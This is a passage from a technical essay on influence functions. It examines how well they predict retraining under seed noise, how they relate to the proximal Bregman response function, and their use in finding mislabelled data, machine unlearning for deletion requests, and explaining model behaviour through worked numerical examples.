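| MNIST | Batch order | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Initial weights | 0.692 | 0.575 | 0.587 | 0.356 |
| CIFAR-10 | Batch order | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.517 | 0.236 |

Changing the initial weights caused more variation than changing the batch order. The results also depended on the type of network. On MNIST, with only the batch order varying, the average p-value for leave-one-out retraining was 0.025 for the two-layer network, 0.370 for the three-layer network, and 0.786 for a vision transformer. The transformer had about 600,000 trainable weights, slightly fewer than the three-layer network, because Nguyen and colleagues trained only small layers added to a larger frozen model.

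These p-values are useful for comparing settings, but we shouldn't read them as exact probabilities. If removing an image had no effect, p-values from a well-calibrated test would average 0.5, and real effects would lower that average, so an average of 0.692 is too high. This is probably because the runs with and without an image shared their initial weights, while the test measured variation across all 2,500 combinations of models. The test also treated those combinations as independent, which makes p-values too low, but this error needn't cancel the first.

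Gradient cosine scores varied least between runs, but on MNIST with different initial weights, no method's average scores, including gradient cosine's, correlated with the average effects of leave-one-out retraining. Influence estimates did correlate with the effect of taking one more training step on the training image being scored. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that influence functions describe a local change to the model while retraining makes a global one, which agrees with Bae and colleagues' argument about the PBRF.

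However, averages over ten initializations are not strong evidence for that conclusion. If the spread of the true effects was a tenth of the run-to-run noise, even perfect estimates would have had a correlation of only about 0.30 with those averages. The ratio was probably higher here, since one image is a larger share of 150 than of 50,000, but a moderate correlation could still have gone unnoticed.

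Nguyen and colleagues recommend relying on attribution only for pairs of training and test examples whose effect is large compared with the noise. They found such pairs in most of their experiments. Influence estimates may help identify them, because the standard deviations of the estimates and of the true effects were well correlated across pairs. A developer who follows this advice still has to train several models before trusting an explanation of any one of them.

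### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the variation between runs as part of what an attribution method should predict. In their framework, a dataset determines a probability distribution over trained models, and each run draws one model from it. Removing an example changes the distribution. To predict the new distribution, they train many models on the full data, each with a different seed, and shift each model by its estimated response to the removal. They compute this estimate with unrolled differentiation or an influence function. The shifted models are approximate draws from the new distribution.

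How influential an example is then depends on how we compare the two distributions of a model output. Mean influence is the difference between their averages, and variance influence is the difference between their variances. Wasserstein influence measures how far the outputs have to move, in root-mean-square terms, to turn one distribution into the other by the shortest route. For two normal distributions with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$, it equals

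$$\sqrt{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}.$$

Suppose a model's output for some test input has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 across seeds. Removing example A raises the mean to 5.5 and leaves the spread unchanged, so its mean influence and its Wasserstein influence both have size 0.5. Removing example B raises the mean only to 5.1 but doubles the standard deviation. Its mean influence has size 0.1 and its Wasserstein influence is about 1.0, so the two measures rank the examples in opposite orders.

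This also happens with real data. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed random subsets of the training data from Concrete and MNIST, retrained, and ranked the subsets by each measure. The top tenth by size of mean change and the top tenth by Wasserstein influence shared 47% of their subsets on Concrete and 54% on MNIST. The top tenths by mean and variance influence shared 8% and 11%, about what chance would give. Of the methods they tested, including influence functions, only exact unrolled differentiation predicted the changes in variance. A developer who wants to know which examples make a prediction vary between runs therefore can't assume that an ordinary influence ranking will find them.

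### Leave-one-out retraining with hundreds of seeds

Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy." On their view, we should expect any method to correlate poorly with leave-one-out retraining when the effect of one example is tiny compared with the noise.

To test this, they trained 500 multilayer perceptrons, each with three hidden layers of 128 units, on the Concrete dataset. They chose four training examples, retrained without each one using many seeds, and compared the models' outputs on one test input with predictions from exact unrolled differentiation. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs. When they first averaged the outputs for each removed example, the correlation rose with the number of seeds and approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the result didn't depend on matching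 the runs.

The noise explanation predicts the steady rise, but a final correlation of 0.9 is weak evidence when it comes from only four examples. For four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so a correlation of 0.9 or more occurs one time in twenty. Also, the experiment tested unrolled differentiation, which follows the whole training run, so it is evidence that single removals have predictable average effects, but not that influence functions predict them.

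In a second experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions with EK-FAC to choose data to discard. They trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. For each model, they found the 5,000 images whose removal should most reduce the validation loss according to that model's estimates, and retrained without them using the same seed. They then averaged the estimates over the ten models, chose one set of 5,000 images, and retrained all ten models without it. Both procedures gave better results than training on all the data, and the shared set gave the larger average improvement.

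If influence functions accurately predicted what happens with a particular seed, the individually chosen sets would have done at least as well as the shared set. Mlodozeniec and colleagues infer that the estimates describe the distribution of models better than any one run. But averaging ten estimates also reduces their random error, so the shared set might have done better whether the estimates describe the distribution or a single run. The improvement over the full dataset is stronger evidence because it came from new training runs. Influence estimates evidently contain some information about retraining, at least when a developer removes thousands of images together.

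### What the estimates converge to at the end of training

Mlodozeniec and colleagues support this view with two theorems, neither of which requires a convex loss. One is about the derivative that unrolled differentiation computes, as training with random batches goes on indefinitely. It assumes the following:

- The curvature of the training loss and the removed example's gradient are bounded and do not change abruptly as the weights move.
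- The step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.
- The weights and the derivative stay bounded, and the weights approach local minima and not saddle points, where the loss curves downward in some directions.
- At those minima, the curvature in every direction is either exactly zero or above some fixed positive value.
- The removed example's gradient has no component in the flat directions, those with zero curvature.
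- Near the minima, gradient descent with very small steps settles at a uniform rate and along a path of limited length.

Under these conditions, the unrolled derivative approaches the influence function's value plus a component in the flat directions. The influence function here uses the Hessian's pseudoinverse, which inverts the curvature where it is positive and is zero in the flat directions.

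The flat component remains because training shrinks an example's earlier effects on the weights only in directions where the loss is curved. In a flat direction, an effect from early in training can persist, and an influence function can't recover it from the final weights. In linear and logistic regression, the flat component is zero throughout training, so the unrolled derivative converges exactly to the influence function.

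To check this result, Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a perceptron on the Concrete dataset. It had two hidden layers of 64 units, small enough for them to compute and invert the exact Hessian. They compared the changes that the two methods predicted for the model's outputs on 103 test points. Late in training, the correlation between the two sets of predictions reached about 90%, and it was higher with smaller step sizes. The flat component made almost no difference, because the gradients of the test outputs lay almost entirely in the curved directions.

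This 90% measures agreement between two estimates, without any retraining. The similar figure for leave-one-out retraining came from a larger network and compared unrolled differentiation with retrained models. Together, the two figures don't show that influence functions predict average retraining with 90% accuracy.

### The best small shift between two distributions

The other theorem leaves out the path of training and assumes a form for the distribution of final weights. In a Boltzmann distribution, weights with a lower loss are exponentially more likely. With example $z$ down-weighted by $\varepsilon$, the probability density is proportional to

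$$\exp\!\big(-\beta\,[\,J(\theta)-\varepsilon L(z,\theta)\,]\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. As the temperature falls, $\beta$ grows and the distribution concentrates on the weights with the lowest possible loss. Training with batches resembles a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which has a Boltzmann distribution as its limit, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues use this resemblance to justify the assumption.

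Suppose we have models drawn from the original distribution and want to turn them into draws from the distribution with $z$ down-weighted. We may move each model by $\varepsilon$ times a smooth function of its weights. We measure how close the moved distribution comes to the intended one by the Kullback-Leibler divergence divided by $\beta$. In the low-temperature limit, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a function that equals the influence function at the global minima does at least as well as any alternative.

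The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 illustrate what "small enough" means. At low temperature the original distribution is concentrated at 4, and the influence function moves it at a rate of $-6$. For $\varepsilon=0.02$ the new distribution is concentrated at 3.878. The influence function predicts 3.880, which is closer than the 3.860 given by a rate of $-7$. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, which removes the 10 completely, the new distribution is concentrated at 2.5, and the rate of $-7$ gives a better prediction (2.6) than the influence function does (2.8). The theorem guarantees the best starting direction and speed, but not the best prediction for complete removal.

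The theorem also assumes that derivatives are bounded, that the nonzero curvatures stay above some positive value, and that the loss on $z$ is the same at every global minimum. The last condition is restrictive. If some minima fit $z$ worse than others, then at very low temperature even a slight reduction in the weight of $z$ would move all the probability to those minima, and no small shift could reproduce that. A network that can fit every example perfectly under squared error satisfies the condition, because the loss on $z$ is zero at every global minimum. The gradient for $z$ is then also zero, so the best small shift is zero.

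The "Boltzmann influence function" in *Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (Ng, Grosse and Ghassemi, 2024) is a different idea. Its temperature rescales a classifier's logits and does not describe a distribution over weights. Ng and colleagues want to know how easily a model could fit each possible label for a new input. Ordinary retraining would be little help, because a large network can learn almost any label, so they use the PBRF's penalties to keep the model near its current predictions and weights. They therefore need the counterpart of constrained unlearning in which an example is added rather than removed.

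### Noise or a different question

The noise account and the PBRF account predict different results as researchers average over more runs. Suppose, as in the first section's invented example, that constrained unlearning of the mislabelled seven lowers the test loss by 0.05, while retraining without it lowers the loss by 0.30 on average. Suppose also that the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across seeds. The average influence estimate should be close to $-0.30$ if influence functions predict average retraining, but close to $-0.05$, however many runs we use, if they approximate constrained unlearning. A single retraining run couldn't distinguish the two, because the noise is much larger than either number.

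Bae and colleagues retrained only once for each of their 20 removed examples. For the five MNIST networks, the Spearman correlations between influence estimates and cold-start retraining averaged −0.02, with a 95% interval from about −0.22 to 0.19 if the five are treated as independent. With single runs, even perfect estimates of the average effect would have an expected correlation below 0.2 if the noise was at least five times as large as the spread of the true effects. Noise that large is quite possible when random images are removed from a training set of about 6,000. Shared initial weights and batch orders would have reduced the noise, but only if the runs stayed close together. Noise alone could therefore explain these low correlations, but Bae and colleagues did not measure the variation between seeds, which would settle whether it does.

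The high correlations with the PBRF don't rule out this explanation, because the PBRF removes the noise and also measures something other than the effect of retraining. At the finished weights, the gradient of the divergence is zero for every training example, so random batches don't move the weights at first. Only the example being unlearned moves them. In ordinary retraining, every batch moves the weights, even if no example has been removed. So even if influence estimates predicted the average retrained model perfectly, they would probably match the PBRF better than they match single retraining runs.

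But noise can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that, in the two-weight model that fits both of its training points exactly, $\theta_2$ starts at a random value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With both points, every run still predicts 2 for the second input. Without the second point, training never changes $\theta_2$, so the predictions for that input have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The influence estimate is zero in every run, so averaging over runs can't recover the shift of $-1$ in the mean or the rise in standard deviation from 0 to 1.

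This example is consistent with the theorems because they describe derivatives at $\varepsilon=0$, and here the distribution of models changes only when the point's weight reaches zero.

Experiments that average over many runs give mixed results. Hong and colleagues averaged over 50 runs, and influence estimates from the exact Hessian still did worse in deeper networks, so something other than noise was limiting them. In the tests of SOURCE, however, influence functions averaged over ten runs reached an LDS of 0.45 against retraining from scratch, which is too high for estimates unrelated to retraining.

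A more direct test would repeat the Concrete experiment with influence functions and more removed examples. At the noise level assumed in the table above, 20 examples with 430 seeds each would need 8,600 training runs. This is feasible because the network is a small perceptron that Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained for only 580 steps. If the correlation with average retraining kept rising towards 1 as the number of seeds grew, the noise explanation would be right for that network. If it levelled off well below 1 while the correlation with the averaged PBRF stayed high, the difference in targets would be the better explanation.

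### Networks that stopped early

The theorem about unrolled differentiation applies to training that goes on forever with shrinking steps, but many networks stop long before they approach that limit. Bae and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed for their convolutional networks on MNIST and trained the Penn Treebank transformer for only ten epochs because it began to overfit.

Training settles most slowly in directions where the loss looks flat. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.001, the unrolled derivative takes about 10,000 steps to get 63% of the way to the value that the influence function assumes. If training stops after 1,000 steps, the derivative has gone only about 10% of the way, so the undamped influence estimate is about ten times too large in that direction. This may be one reason influence functions did worse than TracIn on the networks that Bae, Lin and colleagues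 trained for only three epochs.

The curvature may also be negative where training stopped, and then neither theorem applies. The Boltzmann result assumes that the models have gathered at the global minima, but a network stopped early still has a nonzero gradient. In practice, researchers use the damped Gauss-Newton matrix for such networks, which gives a different formula from the one in the theorems.

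The PBRF result covers that damped formula and doesn't require the network to have converged. For a network stopped early, the influence estimate is therefore still correct to first order for constrained unlearning. Its accuracy for average retraining depends on the network, and no theorem guarantees it.

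## Evidence from use: finding bad labels, deleting data and explaining outputs

An influence estimate that predicts retraining poorly may still be good enough, depending on its use. To find wrong labels, a developer needs a ranking that puts suspicious examples near the top, and can then check them by eye. To delete someone's data, the developer needs a model like one trained without it, so retraining is the standard for comparison. People disagree about what the estimate should approximate when it is used to explain a model's output.

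### Finding wrong labels

Bae and colleagues tested constrained unlearning on labels that they had corrupted themselves. They gave random labels to 10% of about 6,000 MNIST images and trained a perceptron with two hidden layers on the result. They then simulated a person who inspects the images one by one and corrects any wrong labels. The order of inspection came from each image's self-influence, which is the estimated rise in the loss on a training example after removing that same example:

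$$\frac1N\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s)^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

This number is never negative, because $G+\lambda I$ has positive curvature in every direction. A mislabelled image tends to score high. Training on the other images pushes the network towards a different label for images like it, so the network's fit to the wrong label depends mostly on the mislabelled image.

Bae and colleagues also measured self-influence with the PBRF. Inspecting the 20% of images with the highest PBRF scores uncovered more than 80% of the wrong labels, while a random order would uncover about 20%. The influence estimates gave similar results to the PBRF. The LessWrong post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* puts the share found in the top 10% at about 60%. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, the first 600 images would contain roughly 360 wrong labels and the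 next 600 at least 120.

This success can't show whether the estimates approximate the PBRF or retraining, because both targets would rank most wrong labels highly. For example, if the data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with a fitted mean of 4, and the 10 is an error, retraining without the 10 raises the loss on it by 10.1. The PBRF with a damping of 0.25 raises it by 7.5, and the influence estimate is 5.8. For the 1, which ranks second, the three figures are 2.5, 1.9 and 1.4. All three methods rank the numbers in the same order because each multiplies the squared distance from the mean by its own constant.

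Sorting the five numbers by their training loss gives the same order without a matrix. Bae and colleagues compared their scores only with random inspection, so their test doesn't show how much the curvature matrix improves on sorting by loss.

The two targets would give different scores to a wrong label that the network has memorized. *When unlearning is free* (Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a retraining version of self-influence called the label memorization score. It is the probability that a model trained on all the data gives an example its training label, minus the same probability for a model trained without the example. Suppose that 99% of models trained with the mislabelled seven call it a one, and only 2% of models trained without it do. Its memorization score is then 0.97, but its gradient in the finished model is close to zero, and so are its PBRF score and its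 influence estimate.

The ranking might hold even then. With cross-entropy loss no gradient is exactly zero, and a mislabeled example may keep a larger gradient than the correctly labeled examples around it. Comparing both scores on a network that fits every wrong label would show whether the ranking holds. But even a perfect ranking would only find the bad label, not show whether correcting it and retraining would make the network classify the test image correctly.

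### The standard for deleting data

Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to remove their personal data. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2023) interpret this right as also covering what a model has derived from the data. Machine unlearning aims to honour such requests without retraining. Its usual goal, as defined in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026), is a model that behaves as though it had never seen the data. Retraining on the remaining data achieves this by definition, and approximate methods aim to match the retrained model.

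Since training is random, Kleiman and colleagues' ideal is an unlearned model that a statistical test cannot distinguish from the distribution of models trained without the data.

The PBRF doesn't guarantee this, because it stays close to the finished model, which was trained on the deleted data. In the first section's invented example, a company that used constrained unlearning to meet a deletion request would get only a sixth of the effect of retraining.

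### A one-step update with a guarantee

For some simple models, one influence-style step does come with a guarantee about retraining. Guo and colleagues (2020) used such a step to remove data from linear classifiers, and Warnecke and colleagues extended the approach to correcting individual features and labels. To delete a set of examples $Z$, the update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta^\star+H_{\text{total}}^{-1}\sum_{z\in Z}\nabla L(z,\theta^\star),$$

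where $H_{\text{total}}$ is again the Hessian of the summed loss. This is the influence formula for the weights, applied to the model instead of being used to score examples. To correct the examples rather than delete them, the developer subtracts the gradients of the corrected versions from the sum.

Suppose the 10 in the five numbers was a typing error for 5. At the mean of 4, the gradient is $-6$ for the 10 and $-1$ for the 5, so the update is $(-6+1)/5=-1$ and the model moves to 3, the mean of the corrected data. The update is exact because correcting the number changes neither the number of measurements nor the curvature. If the 10 is deleted instead, the influence update moves the model to 2.8, while retraining gives 2.5.

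The guarantee relies on noise to hide errors like the 0.3 left after deletion. When first training the model, the developer adds a term $b^\top\theta$ to the loss, where $b$ is a secret random vector. After the update, the gradient of the loss on the remaining data shows how far the model is from the retrained one. At 2.8, the total loss on 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a gradient of 1.2. Retraining with $b$ lower by 1.2 would have given exactly 2.8. If values of $b$ that differ by 1.2 are almost equally likely, an observer can't tell whether the developer updated the model or retrained it.

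Warnecke and colleagues call an unlearning method $\varepsilon$-certified if, for every set of models, the probability that unlearning produces a model in the set is between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the probability that retraining does. Here $\varepsilon$ is a privacy level, not the weight of an example. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two probabilities differ by at most about 11%. If the norm of the leftover gradient never exceeds $r$, adding noise $b$ with a density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon\|b\|/r}$ is enough for certification.

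A small $\varepsilon$ can require a lot of noise. With $r=1.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the average size of $b$ in one dimension is 12, which would shift the mean of the four remaining numbers by 3. The method is therefore practical only if the leftover gradient is small. For corrected features, Warnecke and colleagues' bound on this gradient grows with the square of the number of affected examples and shrinks with the square of the regularization strength.

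The proof requires all of the following:

- The loss is strictly convex and has second derivatives that don't change too abruptly.
- Training includes an $L_2$ penalty on the weights and reaches the exact minimum.
- The input vectors have length at most 1.
- The developer added the random term during the original training.

Logistic regression can meet these conditions. Warnecke and colleagues trained such models to detect spam and Android malware and to predict income and diabetes. They then removed features such as personal names in e-mails, or replaced values such as a person's sex or marital status, repeating this for 100 random choices of features. On three of the four datasets, the update left a gradient about a tenth as large as those left by a plain gradient update, continued training on the corrected data, or noise alone. The updated models' test losses were also close to those of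 retrained models.

These results agree with the theory, because for a converged linear or logistic model the PBRF differs from retraining only through damping. For deep networks, Warnecke and colleagues offer no guarantee. Their update took less than 30 seconds on a recurrent language model with 3.3 million weights. They propose judging success on such models by how readily the model still outputs a memorized text, such as a credit card number. A model can pass that test and still differ from a retrained one in other ways.

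### Deletion in deep networks

Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, examined why Newton steps often fail on deep networks. The method they studied repeatedly moves the weights by $-H_r^{-1}g_r$, where $g_r$ and $H_r$ are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on the retained data at the current weights. In a small convolutional network trained on FashionMNIST, many of the Hessian's eigenvalues were zero or almost zero, and their number grew as training converged. In a Llama-2 language model, the eigenvalues were also concentrated near zero, and some were negative.

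Directions like these make the steps far too long. A gradient component of 0.001 in a direction with curvature 0.00001 produces a movement of 100. The pseudoinverse doesn't help, because it skips only curvatures that are exactly zero. A damping of 0.01 cuts the movement to about 0.1, but too much damping would leave the model almost unchanged. Bui and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the cube of the step's length, so the damping adjusts to the step. They report that the version for large models performed about as well as the best existing methods, including when deletion requests arrived one after another.

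Damping in the PBRF penalizes distance from the finished model throughout, whereas in Bui and colleagues' method it penalizes the length of each step from the latest weights. Their model can therefore move a long way in total, and the target is a low loss on the retained data, as in warm-start retraining. They prove that, under their assumptions, the method converges to the same loss as retraining, but they describe equal loss as only a necessary condition for successful unlearning.

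McKinney, Thudi and colleagues went in the opposite direction and built their method around constrained unlearning. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), they set out to make a language model less likely to produce certain outputs while changing its other outputs as little as possible. They use the same kind of approximations as the linearized PBRF, which lead to the step

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L_F(\theta),$$

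where $L_F$ is the loss on the text to be forgotten and $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The direction is the one in which an influence function would move the weights for that text. They estimate the curvature with K-FAC.

One of their tests used ToFU, a benchmark in which a language model is fine-tuned on facts about fictitious authors and then has to forget some of them. Because researchers control the fine-tuning, they can compare the model after forgetting with one that never saw those facts. A single step gave a better combination of similarity to that model and general usefulness than earlier methods did. A change designed to stay near the finished model can therefore produce outputs close to those of a retrained model.

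However, the facts in ToFU were among the last things the model learned, and a local change has the best chance of undoing recent training. The result is much weaker evidence about text from early in pretraining. McKinney and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning weakened the unlearning, although applying the same update again often restored it. They give no formal guarantee, and they exclude cases where people withdraw their own data, because removing that data properly might require making the model less useful.

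Other methods use influence only to decide how to treat each deleted example. In *IMU*, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025) raise the loss on the set of examples to be forgotten, giving more weight to examples with more influence on the model's fit to that set. They calculate influence for the last layer alone and don't need the retained data. They report the same degree of forgetting as when every example has equal weight, and 30% better performance on average.

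More forgetting in this sense does not necessarily make a model more like one retrained without the data. A model trained without one correctly labelled image of a seven would probably still recognize it, having seen thousands of other sevens. If a developer raises the loss on that image until the model misreads it, the unusual mistake could reveal that the image was once in the training data.

To save computation, Kleiman and colleagues leave examples with low estimated influence out of the unlearning step, reasoning that the model learned little from them. For models that have an invertible Hessian and meet other regularity conditions, they show that the error in the estimated effect of deleting a share $s$ of the data is at most of order $s^2$. The effect itself is usually of order $s$, so deleting 1% of the data instead of 10% makes the relative error about ten times smaller.

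No such bound covers a deep network, where a memorized example can have an influence estimate near zero, and skipping it would leave in the model what a person might want removed. Kleiman and colleagues checked for this by retraining without the low-influence examples, and the retrained models still predicted those examples well. Attacks that try to detect whether an example was in the training data also revealed no loss of privacy. The filter cut running time by up to about 50%. The checks support the filter on the datasets tested, but they required retraining.

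### When the model fits its data exactly

If a network can fit all its data exactly, low loss on the retained data is not enough to define successful deletion. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) point out in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* that the original model already has the lowest possible loss on that data. A developer could therefore meet this standard by leaving the model unchanged, even though it may still contain information about the deleted examples.

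They also prove that influence updates do nothing useful in this case because every gradient is zero, as in the two-weight model from an earlier section. If a method combines these gradients with random noise, only the noise changes the model. The result covers at least the first step of several popular methods that raise the loss on the deleted data and lower it on the rest.

Block and colleagues therefore choose the simplest model that fits the retained data, for example the one with the smallest weights. In the two-weight model, this rule selects $(1,0)$, the result of cold-start retraining. The choice depends only on the retained data, so if the simplest model is unique, it can't reveal more about the deleted examples than the retained data does.

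To find such a model without retraining, they use the gradients of the model's outputs, which don't vanish when the loss does. A small change $\Delta$ in the weights leaves the output on a retained input $x_i$ the same, to first order, if

$$\nabla f(\theta^\star,x_i)^{\top}\Delta=0.$$

Among the changes that satisfy this for every retained input, they look for the one that makes the model simplest, with an extra penalty to keep $\Delta$ small enough for the approximation to hold. For deep networks, they alternate this step with ordinary training on the retained data. They prove that a suitable penalty gives the exact answer for linear models and linear networks, and they report better results than existing methods in tests that included removing poisoned data.

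The criterion matches actual retraining only if the training procedure also finds the simplest model. Gradient descent from zero finds it in a linear model with squared error, but in a deep network it may reach another solution that fits equally well. A developer would then have a clear standard for deletion, but meeting it would not produce the same model as retraining.

### Explaining why a model behaves as it does

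The LessWrong post accepts the PBRF account. It suggests using influence functions to form hypotheses about how changing the dataset would change a model, because its author saw no strong evidence that the functions predict such changes reliably.

The objection to using influence functions for explanation is that someone who asks why a model gives an answer usually wants to know what it would have answered if it had been trained without certain data. Constrained unlearning starts from a model that has already learned from those data. A comment on the post notes that a model that learns to fit an example and later learns to fit it badly is not the same as one that never learned it.

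Abrupt changes during training widen the gap between unlearning data at the end and retraining without it. Suppose a few thousand worked sums early in training cause a language model to switch from memorizing answers to a general method of addition. If later texts containing numbers keep the method in place, unlearning the original sums at the end would change little. But a model trained without those sums might have learned the method much later, or not at all.

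A defender of influence functions can reply that people use the finished model, and that local sensitivity shows which examples that model relies on. A developer repairing the digit classifier may care more about what now supports the misreading than about how it first arose. On this view, an explanation can be about either the history of training or the support for the model's present behaviour.

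In one case described in the post, influence functions predicted that training a language model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A", and an experiment later confirmed this. The prediction concerns what a model learns from reading a sentence, which is close to the version of the PBRF that adds an example. The result supports using influence functions to study generalization, but it provides little evidence on whether they can identify the examples behind an ability the model already has.

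### Two copies of one example

The defence depends on local sensitivity being high for the examples that a model relies on. Duplicates are a simple way to test this. Suppose the training set contains two identical images with target 1, and a single weight $\theta$ is the model's output for them. Other examples pull $\theta$ weakly towards 0, so the total loss is

$$\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2+\tfrac{0.1}{2}\theta^2.$$

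Its minimum is $\theta^s=2/2.1$, or about 0.952. Without the two images the output would be 0, so they are responsible for all of it.

For the PBRF, the divergence terms hold the outputs at their current values with a total curvature of 2.1. Unlearning $m$ of the copies subtracts their loss, which removes $m$ from that curvature. With a damping of $\lambda$, measured on the scale of the total loss, the shift is

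$$\frac{m(\theta^s-1)}{2.1+\lambda-m}.$$

The influence estimate leaves out the $-m$ in the denominator. The resulting shifts in the output are as follows.

| Method | One copy removed | Both copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −0.043 | −0.952 |
| PBRF without damping | −0.043 | −0.952 |
| PBRF with damping 0.1 | −0.040 | −0.476 |
| Influence estimate without damping | −0.023 | −0.045 |

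Removing one copy hardly changes the output under either leave-one-out retraining or constrained unlearning, as with the ten copies of the mislabelled seven in an earlier section. Explanations based on either target would imply that neither image matters, so this case counts against removing examples one at a time with either target.

The methods do differ when both copies are removed. The undamped PBRF matches retraining, so in this model constrained unlearning correctly shows that the output depends on the pair. Damping as strong as the pull from the other examples halves the measured effect, and the summed influence estimates recover only about 5% of it. The defence of local sensitivity holds here for the PBRF if the developer knows to unlearn both images together, but the usual estimate of the PBRF is badly wrong.

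If the model fits both images exactly, the defence also fails for the PBRF, much as in the two-weight model. Suppose no other example affects $\theta$, which starts training at 0 and ends at 1. Retraining from 0 without the images leaves the output at 0, but with any damping the PBRF stays at 1. Local sensitivity therefore doesn't show that the output comes entirely from these two images.

A high influence score can therefore suggest that the finished model relies on an example, but a low score doesn't rule that out. A developer who finds no influential training image for the misread seven should look for near-duplicates of the mislabelled image and treat them as a group, much as Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence with a given grammatical feature at once. If the network has memorized the whole group, only training without that group will show how much the misreading depended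 on it.
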